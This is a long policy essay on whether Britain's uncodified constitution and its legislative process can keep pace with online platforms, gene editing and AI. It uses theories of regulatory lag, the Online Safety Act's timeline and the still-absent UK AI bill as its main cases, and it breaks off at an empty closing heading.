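# Whether democratic constitutions can keep pace with digital, genetic and AI-driven change

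## The question, and how the British constitution works

Elected parliaments, cabinets answerable to them and independent courts took shape mostly between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, in Britain and the many countries that borrowed from it. These institutions now have to deal with online platforms, gene editing and artificial intelligence (AI), and AI developers release markedly more capable systems every few months. Some writers conclude that the institutions cannot cope. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) argues in *Reimagining Democracy* that representative government was the best system that eighteenth-century technology allowed, because travel and communication were so hard that voters sent one person to a distant room to make laws.

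In *Reinventing democracy* (2024), David Kauders, an investment manager and author, wants a structure of government fit for the present century's complexities instead of "the simplicities of the restoration of the monarchy in 1660". Charles II took the throne that year after eleven years without a king.

This account is historically loose. A subject of Charles II would recognise little beyond the names of the Commons and the Lords. Women gained the vote on equal terms with men only in 1928, and the Supreme Court opened in 2009. Philip Rycroft, who led on constitutional policy in the civil service, counts three Scotland Acts and four Wales Acts in the 25 years after 1997 in *Not by design* (2022). He adds that the working habits of ministries and Parliament barely changed in that time. Most of the failures Kauders lists, such as botched privatisations and the HS2 railway, also have little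 to do with new technology. An institution's age is weak evidence of whether it can keep pace with technology. A better test is what British government did, and how soon, when a particular technology arrived, and applying it requires some knowledge of how that government works.

### What a constitution does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* defines a constitution minimally, as a set of norms that creates and structures the power of government, and perhaps sets its limits. That power includes making laws, carrying them out and settling disputes under them. A king whose word is final on everything has a constitution with one rule. A queen might have the same powers, except that she may not legislate on religion. That exception hardly counts as a limit if she can remove it whenever she likes, but it does if she must first persuade two thirds of her subjects. Lawyers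 call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change than ordinary law. So a constitution allocates power, limits it and sets out how its own rules can be changed.

A constitution's purpose is to enable action as well as to limit power. In *A framework for reviewing the UK constitution*, Thimont Jack, Sargeant and Pannell (2022) cite the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's view that constitutions also build institutions through which people can do together what they could not do alone. On this view, a constitution that prevented every abuse by preventing all action would be a failure.

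### The British version

Most countries have a codified constitution, set out in one document and usually with higher legal force than ordinary law. The United Kingdom, like Israel and New Zealand, does not have one. Its constitutional rules are spread across Acts of Parliament (laws passed by both Houses and approved by the monarch), court judgments and constitutional conventions. Some of the Acts are old, such as the Bill of Rights of 1689, and others are recent, such as the Human Rights Act of 1998. Blick (2012) points out in *Codifying* that nobody can be certain of the constitution's full contents, because people disagree about which practices count as conventions and what they require.

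A convention is a rule of political conduct that people follow in practice but courts do not enforce. For instance, the monarch does not refuse assent to a bill that both Houses have passed. Opening a Lords debate that appears in Parallel Parliament's *UK Constitution* (2025), Lord Beith relayed how Lord Sedwill, a former cabinet secretary (the most senior civil servant), distinguished conventions from laws. Sedwill's explanation was that civil servants could not help a prime minister who insisted on doing something unlawful, but could help with a plan that broke a clear convention but no law.

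The central legal principle is parliamentary sovereignty, which means that Parliament can make or repeal any law and no court can strike down an Act. Rycroft recalls that the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey made the point by treating the Act of Union with Scotland as legally equal to the Dentists Act. Under the Human Rights Act, judges can declare that an Act breaches a protected right, but the Act stays in force unless Parliament chooses to change it. Courts can, however, rule that ministers have acted unlawfully, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when Boris Johnson, then prime minister, tried to prorogue (suspend) Parliament.

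The American president is separate from Congress, but British ministers sit in Parliament and hold office for as long as a majority of the Commons supports them. The voting system usually gives one party that majority, which lets the prime minister make use of Parliament's unlimited power. The Conservative politician Lord Hailsham called the result an "elective dictatorship" in 1976. Patronage gives the prime minister further control over MPs. Lord Anderson (2023), in *Writing a Constitution*, lists the rewards available to loyal MPs beyond ministerial office, including 35 posts as trade envoy and many knighthoods. Anderson writes that the constitution has "always depended more on balances than on checks". Many of those balances rest only on tradition.

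The unelected House of Lords can revise and delay bills. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, the Commons can override the Lords on most bills by passing them in two successive sessions. The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* puts the delay at 13 months or more, long enough for a leading AI developer to release several new models. The Lords can delay a bill that deals only with tax or spending for no more than one month. Apart from these money bills, only seven bills have become law over the Lords' objection, partly because peers see little point in defeating a bill that will come back. By convention, peers also do not vote down measures promised in the governing party's manifesto. The Lords can still veto any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years.

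British constitutional law has hardly any extra protection. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 took away the prime minister's power to choose the date of an election, and a later government with a majority repealed the Act in 2022. Blick cites the political scientist Arend Lijphart's 1999 comparison of 36 democracies, which scored each constitution from 1.0 (most flexible) to 4.0 (most rigid). The UK scored 1.0, along with Israel, New Zealand and Iceland.

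Under devolution, legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have since 1999 made laws on health, education, agriculture and much else, while Westminster keeps defence, foreign policy and the management of the economy. A rule on gene-edited crops can therefore differ between England and Scotland. Westminster could legally override the devolved legislatures or abolish them. The Sewel convention holds that it will "not normally" legislate on their subjects without their consent, but Parliament passed several Brexit bills despite their strong objections. Rycroft expects, however, that an attempt to close the Scottish or Welsh parliament against the wishes of its voters would set off a destructive crisis.

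In principle, Britain should be able to legislate quickly on new technologies. A government with a Commons majority doesn't need a two-thirds vote, a separately elected president's signature or a constitutional court's approval. If Britain is still slow, the causes probably lie mostly outside constitutional law, in ministers' attention, parliamentary time, expertise or the will to act. But the government also controls most of what the Commons debates, so a technology that ministers ignore will get little legislation, even if everyone else is worried about it.

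### Why Britain never codified it

In *Why does the UK not have a “written” constitution?*, David Torrance (2026) relays two reasons for its absence that the academics Vernon Bogdanor, Tarunabh Khaitan and Stefan Vogenauer gave in 2007. The first is that countries usually write a constitution after a revolution, a war or independence, as West Germany did in 1949 and India after 1947, and modern Britain has had no such moment. The second is parliamentary sovereignty, since a document listing what Parliament could not do had no purpose if Parliament could do anything. The Bill of Rights of 1689 protected Parliament against the king but did not protect individuals against Parliament.

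Britain did have an upheaval in the seventeenth century, but Blick reports a common explanation that it came too early, before anyone had worked out the modern idea of a codified constitution. Even so, Oliver Cromwell governed from 1653 under an Instrument of Government that some historians accept as a written constitution. Anderson traces the idea back further, to the Levellers, a radical movement of the 1640s. Neither the Instrument nor its successor of 1657 lasted. The restoration, which Kauders treats as the root of the problem, was in part the end of a British experiment with written constitutions.

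Whether Britain should codify its constitution is an open question again. In May 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds, in a written answer available as Parallel Parliament's *British Constitution* (2026), called flexibility one of the constitution's strengths and said the government had no plans to codify it. In August, Torrance notes, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told journalists that devolving more power strengthened the case for a written constitution. The reason he gave was the need for clear principles about how to run the country, not technology.

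### Three kinds of technological change

Digital change covers online platforms, the collection of personal data, and decisions that software makes or heavily shapes, such as who gets a loan or a benefit. A company can alter what hundreds of millions of people see by updating its code overnight, though the social effects may take years to show. A few firms, most of them American or Chinese, control the largest platforms, but public bodies also run important systems. Online services cross borders immediately, but the firms behind them still have local users, advertisers and often offices, which give national regulators some leverage.

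Genetic change covers research on human embryos, gene editing in people, animals and plants, and engineered organisms. Discoveries can come quickly. Researchers described the CRISPR method of editing DNA in 2012, and laboratories around the world were using it within a few years. Treatments and crops take longer because researchers must follow patients over time and wait for plants to grow. Universities, hospitals and companies share control of the work, most of which happens in places inspectors can visit. But patients can travel abroad for treatments their own country forbids, and seeds, insects and microbes can cross borders on their own. An edited gene that has spread through a wild population may be impossible to remove.

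AI here means systems that learn from very large amounts of data and can then write, program, analyse or carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Developers release new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, within months of each other. They already use their models to help build the next ones, which may shorten the intervals further. Each release affects medicine, schools, crime and defence at once, so the subject belongs to no single ministry. Training frontier models takes enormous computing power, so a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, control their development. British users can often reach a new model on the day it launches. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone can then copy and alter the model, and no government can recall the copies.

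Licences and inspections suit an embryo laboratory much better than a file that anyone can download. A government could handle genetics well and AI badly under the same constitution, so a general verdict that the constitution "cannot handle technology" would be misleading.

### What keeping pace means

A state keeps pace with a technology if it notices the change, decides what to do, acts, and corrects its mistakes before the harm or the lost benefit becomes hard to reverse, and if the public accepts its methods as legitimate. Speed alone is a poor measure, since a bad law that Parliament passes in a week can do more damage than a sound one that takes two years. To notice the change, the state needs people in or near government who understand the technology and can get a minister to listen. It may then deliberately choose to leave something alone, which is different from never having considered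 it. If it acts, it can pass a law, set up a new regulator, provide money or change what it buys. It can correct its mistakes only if somebody finds out whether the measure worked.

A state can be good at one of these tasks and very bad at another. The Horizon scandal, which Kauders mentions, is a good example. Horizon was accounting software that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. It reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches for theft and false accounting. Courts, ministers and Parliament took about two decades to grasp what had happened. In January 2024 a television drama about the case caused public outrage, and by the end of May Parliament had quashed the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with an Act that took about ten weeks to pass. A reform that only helped Parliament legislate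 faster would have done little for the victims, who needed someone in authority to notice the problem years earlier.

The condition of legitimacy is there because a government that acts in haste can lose public consent. Anderson cites surveys for University College London's Constitution Unit, a research centre, in which 79% of respondents in 2022 said that Parliament should always have to consider and approve changes in the law, against 4% who disagreed. Smaller but still large majorities said the same even for urgent matters. Survey respondents do not have to live with the delay they endorse, so support might weaken in a real emergency. But a government that wants to bypass Parliament to act faster cannot assume that voters support it.

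### Too slow and too unchecked

Critics of British government make two complaints that are easy to confuse. One is that it acts too slowly, with laws following new technology years later or never. The other is that it acts too freely, because a prime minister with a majority and few scruples meets little resistance. Lord Neuberger, a former president of the Supreme Court, touched on both in the 2025 Lords debate, calling flexibility a virtue in a fast-changing world but warning that a flexible system can become arbitrary. Recent constitutional writing focuses more on unchecked power. Joshua Rozenberg, in *Safeguarding the constitution* (2026), describes a Constitution Unit report with 28 recommendations, many aimed at loopholes that an unscrupulous government could exploit.

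Making a law quicker to update can weaken Parliament's scrutiny of it. Suppose an Act requires safety tests for any AI model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. Developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, and within a year the figure is out of date. Parliament could let a minister reset it through a statutory instrument, which is law that a minister makes under a power in an Act, with much less scrutiny than an Act receives. A power to amend an Act in this way is called a Henry VIII power, after the king who ruled by proclamation. The minister could then update the figure in weeks, but could also raise it enough to exempt a favoured company, perhaps with few MPs noticing.

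Baroness Coffey, a former cabinet minister, told the Lords that if Parliament codified the constitution's working rules, the text would fall behind what government needed, and ministers would have an excuse to put as many Henry VIII clauses into bills as they could. Coffey opposes codification, and her prediction depends on the kind of document, since a short statement of principles would date more slowly than a detailed manual. Still, a reform meant to restrain ministers could plausibly give them more power in this way.

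## Why law falls behind technology

Coffey's worry about a text that falls behind events is a narrow version of a theory sociologists have debated for a century. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn separated a society's material culture, such as its machines, factories and houses, from the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to those things. He argued that material culture usually changes first and the rest follows after a "cultural lag" that can last decades. In the meantime, the old rules do harm because they suit conditions that no longer exist.

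Ogburn's main test was compensation for accidents at work in the United States. Under the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, an injured worker had to sue and prove that the employer was to blame. Ogburn thought this was tolerable while tools were simple and accidents few. Railways and factories then made serious injuries common. He estimated that about 3,500 men in American industry died at work in 1870, and concluded that the states had needed automatic compensation, without a lawsuit, by some point between 1850 and 1870. Nearly all the industrial states adopted it only in the five years to 1915, roughly half a century late.

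That half-century depends on when one judges the old law to have become bad enough to start counting. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept, reports that critics attacked it for this kind of subjectivity. Ogburn's own facts also point to causes other than slow adjustment. Germany and Austria legislated in the 1880s and Britain in the 1890s, with much the same machinery as America. From about 1840, English and American judges had already changed the law in employers' favour by developing new defences. An employer owed nothing, for instance, if a fellow worker's carelessness caused the injury. American courts also struck down early compensation laws in Maryland, Montana and New York as unconstitutional, which no British court could have done to an Act of Parliament. Some of the American delay came from entrenched constitutional law, and some from a fight over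 who should pay for injuries, which the word "lag" rather hides.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Ogburn measured delay after the event. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, asked why it is so hard to act in time. Genus and Stirling (2018) recount his answer in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, governments could easily control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Both problems have the same cause, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* brings out. Many effects appear only when a product is in wide use, and wide use also makes it hard to change.

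The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply, although he is often cited in support of early regulation. Genus and Stirling list his warning signs, including long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks and the American space shuttle. By this test, an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers is far easier to correct than an equally able one whose weights are public. Collingridge was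 much vaguer about politics. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence over it.

### The pacing problem

Most policy writers now use the phrase "pacing problem", which comes from American legal scholarship, for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a collection of essays on the problem. Marchant argues in his chapter both that computing power, DNA sequencing and several other technologies have improved exponentially and that legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower.

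One of Marchant's examples is the American law on ozone pollution. Congress tied the clean-up duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise the standard periodically. The conflict was foreseeable from the statute itself. It arose because the drafters wrote as if scientific knowledge would not change, and had little to do with the speed of change.

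Exponential improvement in technology is also weaker evidence that law will fall behind than it seems. A chip that is twice as fast usually raises no new legal questions. Problems start when an improvement removes a limit that a rule depends on, for example when a task that only a laboratory could do becomes possible at home. In the collection's foreword, the philosopher Peter French predicts that a growing lag will eventually turn law into an "irrelevant antique", but growth in computing power doesn't support so broad a forecast. Marchant documents the slowing of institutions in the United States, where a statute must get through two separately elected chambers and past a president. This doesn't show that Westminster has slowed too.

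### Where the time goes

The total delay can usefully be split into the time a state takes to notice a change, the time it takes to decide and the time it takes to put the decision into effect. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) makes a similar division for robots that run on general AI models. The first interval ends when the effects become reliably visible, the second when institutions respond, and the third when help reaches the affected workers or regions. Liu counts a new enforceable duty, a formal investigation or money that actually arrives as ending a delay, but not a ministerial speech or a preliminary consultation.

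Technological change can be hard to notice. In Liu's example, a warehouse buys robots that carry goods between shelves while the staff continue picking and packing. Nobody loses a job, so the employment figures don't change, although the pace of work, the hours and the wages may be changing. Liu adds that if companies report only a small share of what they deploy, a government can respond promptly to everything it sees and still be badly behind.

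Separating the time taken to notice a harm, legislate and implement the law changes which reforms look worthwhile. Suppose a state takes four years to notice a harm, two to pass an Act and two more to bring it into force. If Parliament worked twice as fast, the total would fall from eight years to seven. In the Horizon case, a faster Parliament would have made little difference, because nearly all the delay was in noticing the harm. Implementation can also take years. Britain's Online Safety Act received royal assent in 2023 but its main duties began only in 2025, and some of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The stages can overlap, since a regulator can draft guidance while a bill is still in Parliament. Speeding up one stage can also slow another, because a bill that ministers rush through with vague definitions may take years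 longer to enforce.

### What three years can do to a rule

The price of AI can fall sharply while a rule is still being written. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost around 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

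Suppose officials start drafting a rule for a use of AI that costs £10,000 each time, assuming that only well-funded companies can afford it. The rule takes three years to finish. If the cost kept falling 13-fold a year, it would fall by a factor of 13 × 13 × 13, or about 2,200, to less than £5. The regulator would then have to apply inspections designed for a few dozen firms to almost anyone who wanted to use AI this way.

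The rate may well not hold. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the estimate, uses prices since 2023, which is a short record for projecting another three years. The price of achieving any given score also falls more slowly over time, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even if the price fell only 4.7-fold every year, the £10,000 task would cost less than £100 when the rule arrived.

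Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reaches a much smaller figure by another method. Zhu's quality-adjusted price index of more than 3,000 models fell by 0.73 log points a year, which means the price roughly halved each year. Over three years that is a ninefold drop, which would leave the task costing about £1,100. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models process so much more text before they answer. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu follows the range of models on sale. Officials who worry about fraud should probably look at the cheapest model, since a fraudster needs only one, while those planning AI for hospitals will learn more from the cost of finished work.

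A rule can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues warn that thresholds for the computing power used in training may become less effective because of inference-time scaling, which lets a finished model use more computing power to reason through intermediate steps before it answers. A developer could then stay under the training threshold and still offer abilities that the rule's drafters expected only above it. A minister with power to change the threshold could lower it, but the rule would then cover many harmless models as well. Fixing the rule requires a different measure, and choosing one takes expertise as well as speed.

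### Who has to agree

The political scientist George Tsebelis explained slow policy change without reference to technology. His explanation rests on veto players, the people or bodies who must agree before a policy can change, such as a second chamber, a president or a coalition partner. Each player has a preferred policy and accepts any proposal at least as close to it as the current policy is. Policy can change only if there is a proposal that every player accepts.

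A scale from 0 to 10 can represent the strictness of a rule on AI, with the present rule at 2. A player who prefers 5 is three points from the present rule, and so accepts any rule within three points of 5, from 2 to 8. In general, a player who prefers *p* accepts anything between 2 and 2*p* − 2, as far as the scale allows. The table adds one player at a time.

| Player's preferred strictness | Range this player accepts | Range everyone so far accepts |
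|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
| 5 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 2 only, so no change |

The players' positions matter more than their number. Adding a player who prefers 6 would change nothing, because that player accepts everything the player at 5 accepts. But the player at 1 alone blocks three others who all want a stricter rule.

Technology can move the present rule along the scale without anyone amending it, which political scientists call drift. Suppose new methods let developers avoid half of what the rule requires, so its strictness in practice falls from 2 to 1. The player who prefers 1 now has the ideal policy and will block any repair. A veto player who likes the effects of a new technology can therefore keep them by doing nothing. If the rule decays all the way to 0, even the player who prefers 1 wants it strengthened, and all four will accept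 anything up to 2, so they can restore the old level of protection but cannot go beyond it.

Drift can also make a rule stricter. A ban on copying books without permission once mainly affected printers. Computers make a copy whenever they open a file, so the ban came to cover ordinary reading on a computer, until legislators wrote exceptions for temporary copies.

Tsebelis's model fits Washington and Brussels better than London, where a cabinet with a disciplined Commons majority is close to being a single veto player. It cannot explain a British rule that survives only because nobody has put a proposal to the cabinet. Having few vetoes also has a drawback, because a veto that delays a good rule may also stop a reckless one. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge thought learning by trial and error needed interest groups that share power, "each having a veto", because such groups are less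 likely to commit a country to one enormous mistake.

### Objections to the lag story

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, objects that "law lags behind technology" lumps together several different problems. A technology may create a harm that no law covers. It may leave people unsure how an existing law applies. It may make a rule apply to things its drafters never had in mind, or fail to apply to things it should cover. Or it may remove the reason for the rule.

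The remedy depends on the type of problem. After an American inventor named an AI system as the inventor in two patent applications, the UK Supreme Court settled the uncertainty in 2023 by ruling that an inventor must be a person, so Parliament did not need to act. But only Parliament could free early motorists from the Locomotive Act 1865, which was aimed at heavy steam engines and required someone to walk in front of the vehicle. It did so in 1896. Bennett Moses's chapter in the collection by Marchant and colleagues describes the problems with special laws for a new technology. They may leave gaps, they add a second legal regime to administer, and they tend to assume that the technology will not change. Narrow definitions can also favour the groups that lobbied for them.

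In *Law Proofing the Future*, the American law professor Dickinson (2026) takes this last argument much further. He argues that general rules on fraud, negligence, contract and defamation already cover most of what AI can do, and that frightened legislators replace them with brittle statutes that large technology companies help to write. Fraud committed with a cloned voice is still fraud, and a court can treat it as such without an AI Act. But workplace accidents are a difficult case for his argument. Negligence law was general and adaptable, yet injured American workers went largely uncompensated under it for decades. Even after New York reformed that law, insurers there reported paying in about one case in eight. Courts act when somebody sues, and people who are poor or don't know what harmed them seldom do.

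Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, rejects the idea, implied by the word "lag", that law and technology advance separately. She argues that they shape each other from the start. Patents, liability rules and public funding influence which machines people build, and the machines in turn change what people expect from the law. Ogburn's data lend her some support. After American states made employers pay for injuries, companies began safety campaigns, and the accident rate in a large group of iron and steel plants fell by about half between 1912 and 1917. Ogburn admitted that compensation law was not the only cause, but it gave employers a reason to make the machinery safer. A government that thinks it is merely catching up may overlook how its purchasing and research grants influence technology even before it passes a law.

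Another objection is that slowness has value. The political theorist William Scheuerman has argued that liberal constitutions gave law-making to elected assemblies partly because assemblies are slow. Members need time to hear from people a bill would hurt, to discover what its drafters missed and to change their minds. When economic and technical life speeds up, power tends to pass to ministers and officials, who can act within days. On this view, people who demand that law keep pace are also demanding a stronger executive, whether they intend to or not. Scheuerman's argument is strongest for rules that will bind people for decades and weaker where delay itself decides the matter. For example, a developer may publish a dangerous model's weights during the three years a parliament spends deliberating on whether to allow it.

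### What is left of the thesis

Courts and old statutes can deal with much new technology without further legislation, so it is wrong to say that law stands still while technology accelerates. Where law does fail, the cause is often a powerful group that prefers the failure. But rules that rest on a technical fact, such as a quantity of computing power or a price high enough to keep amateurs out, go out of date when that fact changes, and in AI that can happen well before a bill becomes law. Drafters can avoid some of this by writing rules about outcomes and setting dates for review.

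Collingridge's dilemma is also real, but how serious it is depends heavily on whether a technology can be withdrawn once it causes harm. If a bank's lending software turns out to discriminate, a regulator can order the bank to switch it off and compensate the customers, so waiting for good evidence does limited damage. Nobody can switch off an engineered gene that has spread through wild mosquitoes, or recall a model that strangers have copied. For technologies like these, a government has to decide before it has good evidence, and accept that it will sometimes restrict something harmless.

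## Passing an Act of Parliament: online safety and the missing AI bill

When a British government wants to put lasting duties on companies, it normally needs an Act of Parliament, which takes work both before and after the debates in Parliament. A department often starts with a green paper, which sets out ideas for consultation, and follows it with a white paper, which states what the government intends to do. The minister in charge then has to win over colleagues, who for an AI bill would include the Treasury and the ministers for business, policing, health and culture. Departments ask for more bills than Parliament has time for, so a cabinet committee decides which get a place in the next session, which usually lasts about a year. Government lawyers draft the text, and the government announces its planned bills in the King's Speech when the session opens.

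A bill starts in one House, where first reading is a formality and second reading is a debate on its general principles. A committee then works through the clauses, and the whole House considers further amendments at report stage. Third reading is the last vote before the bill goes to the other House, which repeats the same stages. The two Houses then exchange amendments until they agree on a text, and royal assent turns the bill into an Act. Many of its sections have no legal effect until a minister brings them into force, usually by statutory instrument. If the Act leaves the detail to a regulator, enforcement may also have to wait for the regulator's codes of practice.

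Parliament can pass a requirement that ministers never bring into force. In April 2017 it passed the Digital Economy Act, which required commercial pornography sites to check their users' ages. Ministers postponed the start date several times and abandoned the plan in October 2019. Most of these sites had no enforceable duty to check ages until 2025, when one took effect under a different Act.

### Where nearly eight years went

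The Online Safety Act 2023 makes online platforms and search engines assess and reduce the risk that people will come across illegal content. It also makes them protect children from pornography, encouragement of suicide and other harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The table shows the Act's progress from its green paper to the day its child safety duties began.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
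|---|---|---|
| Green paper to white paper | October 2017 to April 2019 | 18 |
| White paper to draft bill | April 2019 to May 2021 | 25 |
| Draft bill to introduction | May 2021 to March 2022 | 10 |
| Passage through both Houses | March 2022 to October 2023 | 19 |
| Royal assent to child safety duties | October 2023 to July 2025 | 21 |

The bill spent 19 of these 93 months in Parliament, about a fifth. Well over half the time had passed before ministers introduced it. Parliament's share rises to about a quarter if we include the roughly five months in 2021 when a committee of MPs and peers examined the draft. But the government halted the bill for nearly five of the 19 months, from July to December 2022, while the Conservative Party replaced Boris Johnson with Liz Truss and then Truss with Rishi Sunak.

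Other events distracted the government and caused part of the delay before March 2022. The consultation on the white paper closed in July 2019, but the government did not publish its full response until December 2020, after a Brexit crisis, an election and most of the first year of the pandemic. Four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state were responsible for the policy between the green paper and royal assent.

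Ministers also disagreed about what the law should do. The hardest question was how platforms should treat legal posts that may harm adults, such as those glorifying eating disorders. The draft bill gave the largest platforms duties about such material. Free-speech critics, many of them Conservatives, objected that companies would delete lawful opinions to be safe, and the government removed those duties in late 2022. A faster timetable in the Commons would not have settled that argument, and a bill passed in 2019 might have resolved it wrongly.

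Parliament used some of its 19 months well. Backbench MPs forced ministers to make senior managers criminally liable in some cases. Peers secured a requirement that age checks on pornography be "highly effective", and Ofcom now relies on those words in most of its cases against pornography sites.

Ofcom spent most of the 21 months after royal assent on its codes, because the Act required it to consult on them and lay them before Parliament. According to the Society for Computers and Law's bulletin *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025), the duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on protecting children in July.

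By then the Act was already a poor fit for private conversations with chatbots, because its categories were built around search engines and services where users post to one another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the bill was stalled in the Commons. In October 2026 Ofcom reviewed the list of content that the Act treats as harmful to children. *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's log of the Act's progress, records that Ofcom chose not to recommend adding AI chatbot content because new legislation might deal with it.

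### What enforcement has achieved

The largest effects so far have come without fines. Slaughter and May's *UK and EU ramp up online safety enforcement* reports that Reddit, Tinder and X brought in age checks as the child safety duties took effect. Two file-sharing services that worried Ofcom adopted hash matching, which compares uploads with a database of known child abuse images. Digital Watch's *Ofcom tightens online safety enforcement across major platforms* (2026) reports that most major pornography services now either check ages or restrict access from Britain.

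Fines have brought in very little money. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a Lords committee, Ofcom's director for online safety, Oliver Griffiths (2026), counted 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that sum. Ofcom began with small, high-risk services, most of them overseas and without British assets that bailiffs could seize. Some have registered in places where companies disclose little about their owners. Griffiths expects large firms to be more likely to pay.

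An unpaid fine can still change behaviour. Ofcom fined the provider of one pornography site £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding request for information (Ofcom, 2026). The site introduced checks and later, according to Reed Smith's log, blocked British visitors.

If a site ignores Ofcom completely, the regulator can ask a court for an order that cuts it off from payment services, advertisers or British internet users. Griffiths concedes that this process is not "particularly speedy". Ofcom can apply only while the breach continues, so a site can block British users when an order looks likely and readmit them later. An unpaid fine alone does not justify an order. According to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026), Ofcom said in May 2026 that it was preparing an application against a suicide forum it had already fined £950,000.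 Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek orders in advance, or act on its own authority in urgent cases. That would be quicker, but it would let a regulator restrict a publisher before a judge had looked at the evidence.

The Act's main purpose is to reduce the harmful content children see, and the early results are poor. Most children in Ofcom's research still reported seeing harmful content within a four-week period, and Reed Smith notes that Ofcom found no significant change in the nine months after the duties began. Nine months is a short time, however, and many services are still adapting. In a survey of 125 services, 59% said they had mostly or fully implemented the Act, but only 41% reported using an age-check method that Ofcom considers capable of being highly effective. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

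Ofcom can revise its codes without a new Act. On 9 September 2026 it issued a measure recommending hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent, and the measure took effect three weeks later. In November it tightened the measures that services must take against child abuse images (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

### The AI bill that has not arrived

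The Sunak government considered a general AI law and decided against one. In a white paper published in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, it set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. Ministers argued that early legislation could burden new companies and go out of date. They left open the possibility of a later law requiring regulators to take account of the principles.

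Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI authority anyway. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but the government gave it no time in the Commons, and it lapsed within weeks when Parliament closed for the general election.

Labour won that election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech of July 2024 said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but it listed no AI bill. During 2025 ministers talked of a broader bill in a later session that might also cover copyright. Such a bill would have been unattractive to the government's business managers in the Commons, because peers had just spent weeks sending an unrelated data bill back to MPs over AI companies' use of copyright works. As of early December 2026, the government has not introduced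 an AI bill.

The most detailed parliamentary challenge to this came in September, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. The committee of MPs and peers heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It called the law on such systems "patchy and confused". Several regulators cover parts of the field, and nobody co-ordinates them. Developers can also pass legal liability to the organisations that use their products, so a council that buys a screening tool may be liable for a bias that only the developer could have found.

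The committee wants an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for the rest, with strong sanctions. Some of the harms it describes are already unlawful. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination whether a manager or a program causes it, which supports the argument that general law can deal with AI. But a person has to suspect discrimination before making a claim, and the committee found that people often do not know that AI was involved in a decision about them. A duty to tell them about AI's involvement would help more than another ban on discrimination.

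The government had two months to reply, and the deadline passed in mid-November without a response. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers will first seek common international safeguards through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and that dedicated legislation will come afterwards. Burnham had told the United Nations in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump had told the same meeting hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

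Diplomacy is probably only part of the explanation. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. A bill about loss of control over frontier models would have little in common with one about prisoner profiling, although people call both "the AI bill".

In October, ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right about its scope and Parliament accepts it, Britain will gain strong powers over AI developers through a cyber security bill, with less debate than an AI bill would receive.

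### The case for waiting

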